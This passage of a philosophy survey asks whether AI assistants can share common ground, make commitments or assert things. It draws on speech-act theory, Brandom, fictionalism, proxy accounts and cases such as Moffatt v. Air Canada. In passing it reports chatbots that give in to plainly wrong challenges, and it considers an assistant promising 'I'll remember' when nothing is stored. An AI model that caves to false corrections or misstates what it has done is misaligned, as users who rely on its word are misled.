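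Someone who finds this hard to accept may prefer a different theory of speech acts. In *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, Harris (2019) comments on an earlier statement of Geurts's view and contrasts it with intentionalism, on which a speech act consists in acting with a communicative intention. An intentionalist can say that the user did tell the assistant something, since she meant to, and leave open whether either has any obligation to the other.

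One could also reject the Acceptance principle. Gilbert requires some sort of acceptance from the person who receives a promise, and Geurts spells this out as a commitment of the receiver's own. But a parent who promises a two-year-old a trip to the zoo seems bound by it, though it is hard to name anything the two-year-old is committed to in return. If small children are exceptions, models might be too, and the user could then be committed to an assistant that isn't committed to her. That still wouldn't give them common ground, which on this theory is *mutual* commitment and so requires the assistant to be committed as well. The case therefore depends on whether a model can be committed in the first place.

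### Brandom's scorekeepers

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives an account of commitment. For Brandom, speaking a language means taking part in "the game of giving and asking for reasons", in which players keep track of what each has committed themselves to and what each is entitled to. Suppose an assistant writes, "This paella is safe for you." If the assistant is a player, it has committed itself to whatever follows from that claim, including that the stock wasn't made with prawn heads. It must not contradict itself, and if the user asks how it knows, it has to give a reason. If it has none, it loses its entitlement to the claim but keeps the commitment, much as someone can owe money without being able to pay.

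For Brandom, the conversational score records commitments, which are social statuses rather than facts hidden inside the speakers. People have these commitments because a community regards and treats them as committed. Users already ask assistants for reasons, point out their contradictions, and get them to retract claims. If being committed is a matter of how others treat you, perhaps models already count as committed.

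*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who treat a model's outputs as claims that they can challenge and it can retract have entered a practice with norms, so they can't rely on its word about one subject and dismiss it on another without a principled reason. This is fair, but the obligation to be consistent falls on the people who treat the outputs this way. It doesn't follow that the model owes them anything, just as consistently trusting a thermometer wouldn't give the thermometer any obligations.

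Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws the opposite conclusion from Brandom. Fenoglio holds that in a conversation between a person and a model, only the person keeps score. Three conditions define the asymmetry: only the receiver enforces standards of correctness, only humans bear accountability, and an output has practical standing only if humans take it up. According to Fenoglio, greater capability would not change these conditions and would only make them easier to forget.

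The conditions aren't equally convincing. The third hardly distinguishes models from people, because people depend on uptake too. Fred's offer to mow the lawn comes to nothing when Wilma laughs it off. The first looks doubtful in practice, because an assistant will often correct a user who says that prawns aren't shellfish. Fenoglio can reply that the user still decides whether the correction stands, but the same is true of a friend's corrections. The argument therefore depends mostly on accountability.

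For Fenoglio, to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of losing your entitlements. Fenoglio denies that any behaviour could demonstrate that a system occupies this position, so a more impressive model would not refute the argument. But we also learn little from the argument about what models are like inside, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in such a position. On this reading, an assistant might be kept out of common ground more by facts about society than by facts about the assistant itself.

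Fenoglio's picture is also hard to combine with Geurts's. If humans bear all the commitments in these exchanges, they must bear them to someone. The Acceptance principle rules out the model, so it must be other people, such as a colleague who will read the report or the guests who will eat the paella.

### Whether anyone can sanction a model

The most developed argument against counting models as parties to common ground concerns assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. Assertion matters here because, on Geurts's theory, the user's claim about her allergy could be common ground only if the assistant could commit to claims too. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity that asserts must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

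According to Butlin and Viebahn, language models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement, because the function of their outputs is at most to be probable continuations. Models further trained for correctness, or for staying close to their sources, may meet it, but they fail the second requirement, sanction. The products people chat with have had some further training of this kind, so sanction is the requirement that matters for them.

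Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report what Butlin and Viebahn take sanction to involve:

1. Those who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, since users notice which ones make things up. Some may meet the second, because developers use human ratings of a model's answers to shape its behaviour. Butlin and Viebahn think even advanced chatbots fail the third.

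Butlin and Viebahn defend the third condition with the example of a thermometer. It has a button for people to press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its reliability and it responds to their verdicts, but it seems absurd to say that it asserts that the room is at 19 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. The thermometer has no stake in being right. Butlin and Viebahn don't offer a theory of interests, but they suggest that to have interests a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings. Geurts's taxi driver had his obligations whatever he was thinking, but if commitment requires sanction, and sanction requires interests, we again have to ask about the speaker's mind.

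Schlangen (2025) told dialogue researchers in a talk, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." The consequences may be as slight as someone's annoyance or as serious as prison. Schlangen argues that a person who repeats what she has heard can normally pass a challenge back to her source, but loses this option when the source faces no consequences. If a dinner guest asks how the user knows that the stock is safe and she answers "the fishmonger told me", the fishmonger is accountable for the claim. If she answers "the assistant told me", she is responsible for it herself, quite possibly without having expected to be.

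Schlangen considers several remedies and finds them inadequate. Users can abandon a model that gives bad replies, or its developer can retrain it, but this gives accountability only in aggregate. Adding a source to every claim doesn't help much if the attribution is as unreliable as the claim. Checking claims quickly is more promising. "This is the correct solution" does less harm when a test follows immediately, because the user doesn't have to rely on anyone's word for long. But this remedy doesn't suit a promise to remember something next week, which the user can't test until then.

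In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) approaches the same gap from Brandom's perspective. For Piwek, a speaker cares how others assess what she says and engages with how they assess one another. In July 2024 he challenged two chatbots on the product of two large numbers. Gemini always gave in, even when the challenge was plainly wrong, and ChatGPT always promised to recompute. Piwek thought both responses were suitable for a machine but nothing like those of someone who cared about having been right. The models are more than two years old, so their behaviour is weak evidence about current ones. But his conclusion depended little on that behaviour, since a model could defend its arithmetic very well without caring whether it was right.

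Commitment may not require caring about losing credibility, though. A man who no longer minds what anyone thinks of him still commits himself when he says "I'll pay you back". Butlin and Viebahn could answer that losing credibility is bad for him whether he minds or not, because one day he will need somebody to believe him. But then commitment depends on interests rather than feelings, and it is less obvious that a model lacks interests than that it lacks feelings. If an assistant has what Chalmers calls a quasi-desire to be helpful, users who stop believing it frustrate that desire. This reply may prove too much, because a thermometer could, with a little generosity, be described as having something like a desire to be accurate. Anyone who wants to argue that the assistant can make commitments needs to find a relevant difference between it and the thermometer.

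### Halfway to asserting

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. First, being informative is plausibly part of what chatbots are for. Second, chatbots shift between modes, so a false sentence counts as an error in an answer but not in a story written on request. Third, they do much of what people expect of someone who asserts things. They defend and explain a claim, avoid immediately contradicting it, and retract it when it turns out to be unsupported. A thermometer does none of this. Williams and Bayne say that if engineers gave it all these abilities, the intuition that it couldn't assert anything would start to weaken.

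Williams and Bayne nevertheless take the objections seriously and conclude that chatbots are *proto-asserters*, somewhere between things that assert and things that don't. They compare them to a toddler who, when asked what she did today, says "zoo!" Perhaps she hasn't quite asserted that she went to the zoo, since she may have only a hazy grasp of what the word means and of what her listener knows. Losing credibility wouldn't be bad for her in any robust sense either, so she does no better than a chatbot on Butlin and Viebahn's third condition. Yet carers correct her ("that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros"), she learns from it, and in time she asserts things as anybody else does. Williams and Bayne find it implausible that this change happens on a particular day. They don't claim that chatbots are like toddlers in other respects, and they suspect that toddlers are closer to being full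 asserters.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom they quote, reject the idea that speech acts such as promising and asserting can be performed partly or to some degree. Promising seems harder to divide than asserting. Someone can half understand a word, but it is hard to say what half a promise to remember a user's allergy would entitle the user to.

The commitment theory has trouble here because C(x, y, p) has no intermediate value. A defender of models could introduce partial commitments and argue that, when both sides have them, they produce partial common ground. Young children already give some reason to do this. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, welcome Geurts's approach because it bears on the old puzzle of how young children ever start to converse if even basic conversation requires thinking about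 what others think about one's own thoughts. A theory that doesn't require this of children should presumably let them share some common ground with their parents before they are fully answerable for what they say.

But adults treat children as future members of the practice and hold them to a little more each year. The toddler they correct is the same person who will later have to get it right. With a chatbot, it is much less clear that there is a single learner who goes through the stages. Williams and Bayne have shown that failing the sanction requirement needn't put chatbots on a level with thermometers, but their argument doesn't identify anyone the user could hold to the commitment "I'll remember".

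### Joint action with one full partner

In *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, Strasser (2024) questions whether both partners in a joint action must meet the same conditions. Adults act jointly with small children, who lack many of the abilities that philosophers include in their definitions of joint action. Strasser proposes that people and artificial systems might likewise perform *asymmetric joint actions*, in which each partner contributes different abilities.

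One ingredient is a minimal sense of commitment, which Strasser takes from the psychologist John Michael and colleagues. A full commitment normally involves an expectation on one side and a motivation on the other, but either one alone is enough for the minimal sense. In the most minimal case, only the human partner has this sense. The user expects the assistant to remember her allergy and feels let down when it doesn't, but nothing corresponding needs to happen in the assistant.

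This doesn't mean that anything a person gets attached to is a partner. *From tools to social agents*, an earlier defence of asymmetric joint action, requires artificial partners to meet minimal conditions of agency and coordination. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel suggest that some exchanges with such systems may fall between using a tool and dealing with someone socially.

All this may well be right about planning a dinner with an assistant, but it is less useful as an account of common ground, because a *sense* of commitment is a state of the person who has it. The user's sense that the assistant has committed itself explains why she stops mentioning the allergy, but C(a, u, p) could still be false. Strasser's proposal is about acting together, which people can perhaps do without common ground, as Harris's two generals did. Deriving common ground from the proposal would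 require mutual commitment with only one party committed, and it is hard to see how that commitment would be mutual.

### Commitments on a public record

Another line of work uses commitments to avoid making claims about what speakers think. In 1970 the logician Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a *commitment store* for each party to a discussion, a list of the statements they have made or conceded and not withdrawn. The list needn't match what anyone believes. Others can challenge a speaker who contradicts an item on it, whatever she privately thinks.

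Computer scientists later applied the idea to programs that interact with other people's programs. Munindar Singh objected to standards that defined a message by the beliefs and intentions of the program sending it, because nobody outside can check those. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create, each owed by a debtor to a creditor. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti defined the stages such a commitment can go through. In their terms, the request to remember the allergy creates a possible commitment, with the assistant as debtor and the user as creditor. The assistant puts it into force by saying "I'll remember". If the assistant suggests prawns next week, the commitment becomes "violated", and we can establish this without taking a view on the assistant's inner life.

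Machines can easily have records like these, since the people who designed them had machines in mind. A commitment store needs only rules for adding and removing commitments, so nobody has to argue that the machine has quasi-beliefs. If both sides can read the store, it even has some of the openness of common ground.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built such a record for debates between people and language models. Their platform, PERSUASIO, applies the same formal rules to both and counts each sentence as one of six moves, such as claiming something, asking why, conceding or retracting. Claims and the reasons offered for them go into the speaker's store. Conceding adds the opponent's claim to that store, and retracting removes a claim from it. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing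 their own.

Thirteen students and nine versions of three language models took part in 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Crowdworkers who compared excerpts found all nine model versions more persuasive than any of the students. But a student ranked first by wins and losses, and several other students finished near the top. So a debater can sound convincing without faring well by the record of what it has claimed and conceded, and users can't judge how it fares by how convincing it sounds. The win-loss ranking is a rough measure, however. Few of the debates involved people, and the models, among them GPT-4o and Grok 3, are no longer recent.

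In PERSUASIO, a model also does some of the scorekeeping that Fenoglio reserves for people. In every debate that included a student, GPT-4o determined which of the student's sentences counted as claims or concessions and updated the store. Fenoglio could reply that this bookkeeping has standing only because the researchers chose to rely on it. That seems right, but Fenoglio would then be conceding that a model can do the clerical part of scorekeeping.

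It is less certain that the commitments in the stores belong to anyone. Robinson and colleagues let each model judge whether its own words amounted to a concession that should lose it the debate, and they note that some models may concede too readily and others not readily enough. A model that never classified its own words as a concession could not lose by conceding. People who are accountable for what they say are not usually the only judges of whether they have gone back on it.

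The students' entries raise the same doubt. The students had agreed to argue from the left in some debates and from the right in others, so one student's store might contain a claim on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday. Nobody would call that student a hypocrite, because the commitments counted only within the game. A store entry therefore doesn't by itself bind even a human. Minutes recording that someone agreed to book a room are good evidence of a commitment, but the commitment exists because her colleagues can hold her to it. They could do so without the minutes, and an entry that named the wrong person by mistake wouldn't bind that person.

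A public record could still help the user with the allergy a lot. It would show her what the assistant had undertaken to do, and if the entry were marked "violated", she would not have to argue about what it had said. Among the trading programs that Singh's approach suits, that mark can also hurt the program's owner, who usually stands to lose money or customers. If this possible loss is what makes the recorded commitment binding, the user's real debtor may be whoever runs the assistant. Otherwise, a defender of models has to explain why marking the assistant's commitment "violated" differs from pressing the thermometer's button.

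## Views on which no one, or the company, is the other party

Anyone who doubts that a model can accept things or make commitments needs to explain why talking to an assistant feels so much like sharing information with someone. Users may be mistaken, they may be playing along with a pretence, or the other party may be the company that deployed the model.

### Words without facts

Worden thinks users are mistaken if they believe they share common ground with a language model. In his account, common ground consists of facts that each person represents in roughly the same way and updates as the conversation goes on. These facts are part of each person's wider model of the world. A language model has no world model, only patterns of words, so it has nothing it could share.

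In one of Worden's examples, two people are waiting and only Fred is in sight. A says "he will come", and B answers "we will set off then". They understand "he" and "then" because of facts they already hold, and each remark adds a fact they can use to understand later ones. When the user with the shellfish allergy asks "and what about Friday?", a friend would take into account that she can't eat prawns. In his view, an assistant only produces the kind of words that tend to follow such a question.

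He gives two explanations for the illusion. The first is that developers trained the models on conversations between people who did have common ground, so the patterns the models learned contain traces of it. The second is that people readily assume there is a mind behind anything that converses with them, so "even when there is no common ground, we invent it."

His evidence is weaker than his explanation of the illusion. He claims that a language model can recite the rules of chess but can't complete a legal game, because it has no facts about the game to check a move against. This was already out of date when he wrote it in January 2026. In August 2025, general-purpose models played a public tournament on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and finished games by checkmate, although some weaker entrants forfeited games by making illegal moves. It is hard to see how a system could reach checkmate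 legally without something that functions as a set of facts about the board.

Worden also maintains that digital electronics fully accounts for what happens inside the computer. But a description of a brain in terms of cells and chemicals might be complete too, and we wouldn't infer that its owner has no facts. Worden has built a model of common ground in conventional software, which stores each fact with a probability and a degree of prominence. He regards it as proof that engineers can build such models, and it presumably runs on electronics as well. So his objection must be to how neural networks represent things, in particular that they don't do so stably, and experiments can test this.

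*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) appeals to a different alleged deficiency, that language models can't learn causal relations. It argues that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, so models can't understand other minds or perform speech acts. This argument also depends on a claim about what models can't learn, and is no stronger than that claim.

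### Playing along

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that most users aren't mistaken, because they are playing make-believe. He builds on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a *prop* is an object whose real properties help determine what the players should imagine. A doll is a prop in a game about a baby. If an actor playing Brutus stabbed Caesar with a banana, the audience would know to imagine a dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew the banana intended.

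For Mallory, the text a chatbot produces is a prop too. He thinks it is literally meaningless, because the main theories of meaning require things he believes chatbots lack, such as an intention to communicate or the ability to follow a convention they could have broken. But the text is meaningful within the game, because a fictional character is speaking. He limits this claim to the chatbots that existed when he wrote.

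Mallory's main example is the early chatbot ELIZA, playing a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory points out that if she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably also have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she didn't want a colleague watching.

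People can learn about the real world through make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and finds out where a real town is. Similarly, "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false on Mallory's view, but the hearer still learns when to turn up. One explanation he considers is that each fiction has its own common ground "workspace", from which people export claims into the official common ground.

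In the allergy example, then, the user's inability to eat shellfish is common ground only within the fiction. If she tells her husband, "The assistant says there are prawn heads in the stock", the claim about the stock can become common ground between the two of them. The assistant is a source for their common ground but not a party to it, much as a cookery book might be.

Stone and Stojnić reject Mallory's starting point. They argue that words get their ordinary meaning from the conventions of a language and from their history in it, whatever the speaker intends. Most of their evidence comes from human mistakes. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has said something false. She would lose the point in a quiz even though she never intended to use that word. A doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget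 the test at 4pm", has sent a meaningful message, and the nurse who carries out a test can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

If Stone and Stojnić are right, nobody has to pretend anything to read "There are prawn heads in the stock" as a true or false English sentence. But they distinguish what the words mean from what the system means by them, if it means anything. A user could understand the sentence and still be pretending that someone is telling her this. Their argument therefore removes one reason for fictionalism, but the speaker could still be fictional, and a party to common ground would have to be more than a fictional speaker.

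The two accounts treat "I'll remember" differently. On Mallory's account, it is true in the game that a character has made a promise, and a paella recipe a week later is a disappointing turn in the story. Stone and Stojnić can make the more damaging claim that the sentence was false if nothing in the system was going to retain the information. They can say this without deciding whether anyone asserted it.

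### Relying on the answer in earnest

A user with a serious food allergy who eats what an assistant recommends doesn't seem to be playing a game. Mallory answers that people use pocket calculators in the same way. They treat the calculator as something that answers questions, although it doesn't understand numbers, and then use the results to pay real bills. Someone buying a ticket from an automated booking system can also play along with the conversation and end up on a real train.

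This reply works for the recipe. The user gets information about a stock from the game, and that information would be just as true if nobody had been talking to her. The promise is different, because she comes away believing that someone has committed to doing something. Without the pretence, she has only a prediction that the software will store a note and supply it next time. She may be right to rely on that, as she relies on her calendar, but it gives her no claim on anyone.

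Mallory's way of telling belief from make-believe also suggests that the user with the allergy isn't merely pretending. He looks at how a state of mind fits with everything else a person thinks and does. A theatre audience doesn't call an ambulance when Caesar is stabbed, but the user acts on the promise after the conversation ends, by leaving the allergy out of next week's request. She must believe something, though it may only be that the product works. Mallory accepts that some people who deal with chatbots are in error, but his theory gives no way to tell how many. His theory seems to fit someone chatting to a bot for fun better than it fits her.

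### Respect between speakers

Another argument that the sharing is only apparent comes from ethics. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses the term *discursive respect* for a disposition to give proper weight to what one's partner wants from a conversation and to act accordingly. In outline, he argues:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models can't have it.
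3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way people do when assertion works as it should.
5. That takes the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

This bears on common ground because Almotahari follows Stalnaker in treating an assertion as an invitation to update one's state of mind and, with it, the common ground. If he is right, an assistant never issues such an invitation.

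Most of the argument concerns the second step. Almotahari holds that when two people depend on each other in a joint project, respect from one creates a duty of respect in the other. A person who takes the benefit and gives nothing back is "mooching". He imagines asking a lost-looking stranger at a railway station whether they need help, then interrupting their explanation to say he was just curious and wish them luck. He has wronged the stranger a little. But if he closes a browser tab while a language model is replying, he owes it nothing. If the model had discursive respect for him, he would owe it some in return, so it can't have any.

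He also considers the reply that models might have "quasi-respect", a substitute that plays the same role without the human associations. He answers that anything playing the same role would create the same obligation. Some people feel that they should be polite to chatbots, but he compares them to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't a dog. He thinks both feelings come from a pretence that has carried over into the rest of life, a view close to Mallory's.

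The argument seems vulnerable where it infers what a model lacks from what people owe it. Almotahari suggests that we may owe models nothing because nothing we say can hurt them or make them "feel small". If that is the reason, we would owe them nothing however much weight they gave to our goals. An assistant that checks the stock for prawn heads, because the user wants a dinner she can eat, behaves just as someone with discursive respect would. The user's freedom to close the tab on it may show only that it can't be wronged, not that it lacks discursive respect.

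Almotahari could reply that a disposition counts as respect only if its owner can be wronged. This would save the second step but make the first much harder to accept. Plausibly, cooperative speakers must care what their partners want to know, but it is less obvious that they must also have feelings that can be hurt. The argument would then be close to the view that a speaker must have interests of its own, which Butlin and Viebahn defend more directly.

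Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves some room for common ground. Almotahari uses "assertion" in a narrow sense and allows that people may gain knowledge from models in other ways, perhaps as animals do from one another's signals. A warning about prawn heads might still enter common ground as what Stalnaker calls a manifest event, like the lights going out, if the model can notice and accept things. A promise fits this pattern less easily, because noticing the words "I'll remember" on a screen doesn't bind anyone to remember.

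### The company as the party

All these views leave the user without a partner. *Proxy* accounts give her one by treating the model as an instrument through which somebody else speaks. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Philip Nickel, who in 2013 compared artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for flour. She says the words, but her father makes the request and is responsible for it. Nickel thought that responsibility for what machines say lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all". Mitchell Green and Jan Michel later argued that text-generating systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them.

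A company meets several conditions that seem to exclude models. It has interests, it can lose customers who stop believing it, and people can sue it. On the commitment theory, C(x, y, p) could hold with the company as x and the user as y. The user could be committed to the company in return, so the two could have mutual commitments and therefore common ground. Mentalist theories are harder to apply, because probably nobody at the company has heard of the allergy. Mentalists would have to say that the company accepts whatever its systems store.

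Williams and Bayne think this solution has potentially fatal problems. One is that ordinary speech by proxy has a clear principal, the person whose speech act it is. The father knows that he wants flour. If a restaurant's booking assistant replies "I've noted the allergy", the restaurant is an obvious principal, even if another company developed the model. A general-purpose assistant discussing paella has no equally obvious principal, since the developer has no view about the paella and it is implausible that the user is making promises to herself.

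Stone and Stojnić raise a related objection, that the company's intentions can't be what gives a chatbot's words their meaning. When a bank sends out form letters, its staff have decided what the letters should tell customers. The engineers who design a chatbot don't decide the form and content of its replies in the same way. When ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" in its chat with Guinzburg, no designer had determined that the phrase should refer to her essays.

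However, an organisation can be answerable for words it didn't choose. A hotel doesn't script everything its receptionist tells callers, but if she assures a guest that the kitchen can avoid shellfish, the guest will reasonably hold the hotel to it. So defenders of proxy accounts need a reason to treat each sentence as given on the company's behalf, but they don't have to show that the company wrote it. A dispute over an air fare shows how the law has approached this.

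### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for flights after the death of their grandmother and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare retroactively, within 90 days, but linked to a page on the same website which explained that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare. Hong and Foster recount in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* that Moffatt applied for a partial refund on 17 November but didn't get it.

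Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this submission remarkable (Khan, 2024, *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*). He considered the chatbot just a part of the airline's website.

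He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, explains that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, since customers, according to Business Law Today, don't have to double-check one part of a website against another. The damages were about 650 Canadian dollars, the difference between the two fares, and interest and tribunal fees brought the award to about 812 dollars.

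Air Canada's defence in effect made the chatbot, which had no money to pay damages, the only party to the conversation. Rivers could reject the defence without a theory of assertion because he saw no relevant difference between a chatbot and a static web page. But a web page isn't a proxy speaker like the girl in the shop. The decision therefore shows that a company can be answerable for a chatbot's words, while leaving open whether the company was a party to the conversation.

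The case also concerned false information about an existing policy, whereas "I'll remember" is a promise about the future. Moffatt didn't have to show that anyone had promised anything. The decision also isn't a strong precedent, since the tribunal isn't a court. McMillan adds that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence at all. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with people's liability for tools they had programmed in advance.

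### Electronic agents and later cases

Contract law faced a version of this problem well before chatbots. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every American state has adopted, allows a person to form a contract with an "electronic agent", a program that acts without anyone reviewing what it does. Despite the name, the drafters regarded such a program as a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. A customer can therefore have a binding agreement with a company even if none of its employees knows about it, which supports the proxy view.

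A newer California statute, AB 316, has applied since January 2026. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute other things, such as whether the harm was foreseeable.

Judges haven't treated everything a model produces as its company's word. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that the system could be wrong and a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Moffatt, by contrast, had no reason to distrust the airline's chatbot about its fares. A company's responsibility for a model's output seems to depend a good deal on what the company has led the reader to expect.

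In the same month, a federal judge in Florida let most of a lawsuit against Character Technologies go ahead. The company runs a service on which users talk to invented characters, and a mother had sued it over her teenage son's death. The judge declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed claims that the app was a defective product. A company can therefore be liable as the maker of a product without being a speaker. If the user with the allergy received compensation for a faulty memory feature, that wouldn't show that the company had shared any common ground with her.

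### Responsibility owed to one hearer

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But he denies that the proxy view covers most of what a more capable assistant would say.

Löhr imagines a future Alexa that runs the home and adapts to its owner over about a year. The manual warns that the device will make mistakes while it learns. The device tells its owner that the sun is shining when it isn't. It doesn't turn the oven on at six as asked, so dinner is cold. It "promises" to buy a new product on release and then fails to. Amazon would be responsible for a defective device, but this one works as described, and the company can neither see why it made these mistakes nor simply make it learn.

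These gaps differ from those that philosophers have discussed for driverless cars. A careless driver is accountable to the whole community as well as to the person he hits, but when a speaker breaks a promise, normally only the person who received it is entitled to complain. Löhr objects that proxy accounts provide someone responsible for the device, when the user is looking for someone responsible *to her* for what it said.

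He concludes that we must either broaden our concept of responsibility so that chatbots can bear some of it, or accept that they don't really speak and that we have no language for what they do when they seem to promise or apologise. He prefers the first option.

The dilemma is less severe in the allergy example than in Löhr's own cases. His Alexa keeps changing as it learns, in ways nobody at Amazon controls. A present-day assistant instead carries over stored text, which the company's software saves and retrieves. If the assistant said "I'll remember" and no note exists, the company can find that out. It could also have designed the product to say "I'll remember" only after saving a note. The company therefore can't easily claim that the failure was beyond its control.

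*Moffatt* also suggests that a company can owe a duty to a particular person over words that none of its staff chose. Löhr could reply that the airline's duty came from its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and that the chatbot's words didn't themselves bind anyone. This reply is fair, and it means the law may compensate the user without recognising the promise she thought she had received.

Even if we deny that chatbots speak, we can still describe them. On Stone and Stojnić's account, we can still call "I'll remember" true or false. But the user would have no one who owed her anything. Broadening the concept of responsibility wouldn't obviously change that, since a chatbot we agreed to call responsible still couldn't pay for her medical treatment.

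### If the answer depends on the framework

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, suspects that many of these disagreements result from the theories people bring to them. Someone who thinks speaking requires the intentions Grice described will conclude that models don't speak, and someone who thinks it requires a causal connection with the world may conclude the same. In each case the theorist has treated a requirement of one theory as a requirement for using language at all.

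Leighton prefers to begin with what the theories have in common. Language helps people coordinate because participants take up what others say, repair misunderstandings, and correct mistakes. In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for, hears about the Eiffel Tower, and explains that she meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and tells her about the town's replica tower with a cowboy hat on top. A model that can do this participates in the practice to that extent. Further requirements are worth adding only if they help with a particular purpose, so Leighton asks in what sense models speak rather than whether they really do.

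Leighton argues that models are *norm-sensitive*, because they adjust to the norms of conversation, but not *norm-responsible*, because they don't recognise themselves as bound by those norms. If a user corrects a model about the capital of Australia, it will apologise and give the right answer, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. He doesn't think a memory feature would change this, since retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as owning it. He calls the outputs "commitment-apt" because they can function as commitments in a discussion, but he holds that the commitments belong to the humans involved.

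This limit doesn't fit comfortably with the rest of Leighton's approach. He objects to theorists who build their own requirements into speaking, but he builds self-awareness into responsibility and treats the gap as one better training won't close. A philosopher who thinks of commitments as statuses that a community confers could call self-awareness another optional requirement. Leighton may still be right about responsibility, but he can't show this while remaining neutral between frameworks.

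But if he is right that whether models speak depends on the framework, and the same goes for whether they are parties to common ground, the acceptance theorist and the commitment theorist could stop arguing over whose definition is correct. The assistant might count as a party when we want to explain why "and what about Friday?" gets a sensible answer, but not when we want to know who owes the user an apology. The two theorists would still disagree about matters of fact, such as whether a model keeps taking the user's allergy into account when she rewords her request for a recipe, because the choice of framework doesn't affect what the model does.

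They would also still have to settle who is responsible for an assistant's "I'll remember". Leighton divides responsibility among the developers who train a model, the deployers who decide where to use it, and the users who decide whether to rely on it. But the user asked the assistant to remember so that she could stop checking. If the developer and the deployer blame each other, and both tell her she should have checked, it won't help her that all three agree about the sense in which the model speaks.

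## Whether a model holds anything steadily enough to share it

If a user can talk an assistant out of any claim just by objecting to it, her agreement with the assistant means little. A system that drops every claim under challenge contributes little more to common ground than a record of what the user says. Worden's complaint that language models have no stable representation of a common ground is one version of this worry.

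A model can be steady in several ways, and it can do well on one and badly on another. It might treat the allergy the same way however the user words her question. It might keep to a claim when she disputes it during a conversation. Or it might take the same position in a new conversation as in the last one, which is separate from whether it still has her details.

### Rewording the question

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked language models roughly 8,000 questions on topics such as euthanasia and women's rights, varying the wording, language and format. They also gave some of the questions to 165 people, about half of whom answered several rewordings of the same question. The large models, including GPT-4o, were at least as consistent as the people. Like the people, the chat models were less consistent on euthanasia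 than on women's rights.

Rewordings that change a question's logical form reduce consistency more. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote four variants of each of 350 logic questions. The models stayed consistent 94 to nearly 100 percent of the time when a question was put into the passive voice. But when a statement like "if it is raining, the ground is wet" became "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", GPT-5.4-mini's consistency fell to 72.4 percent. That model answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3 percent of them. On that measure, the larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6 percent and o4-mini scored 96.9 percent.

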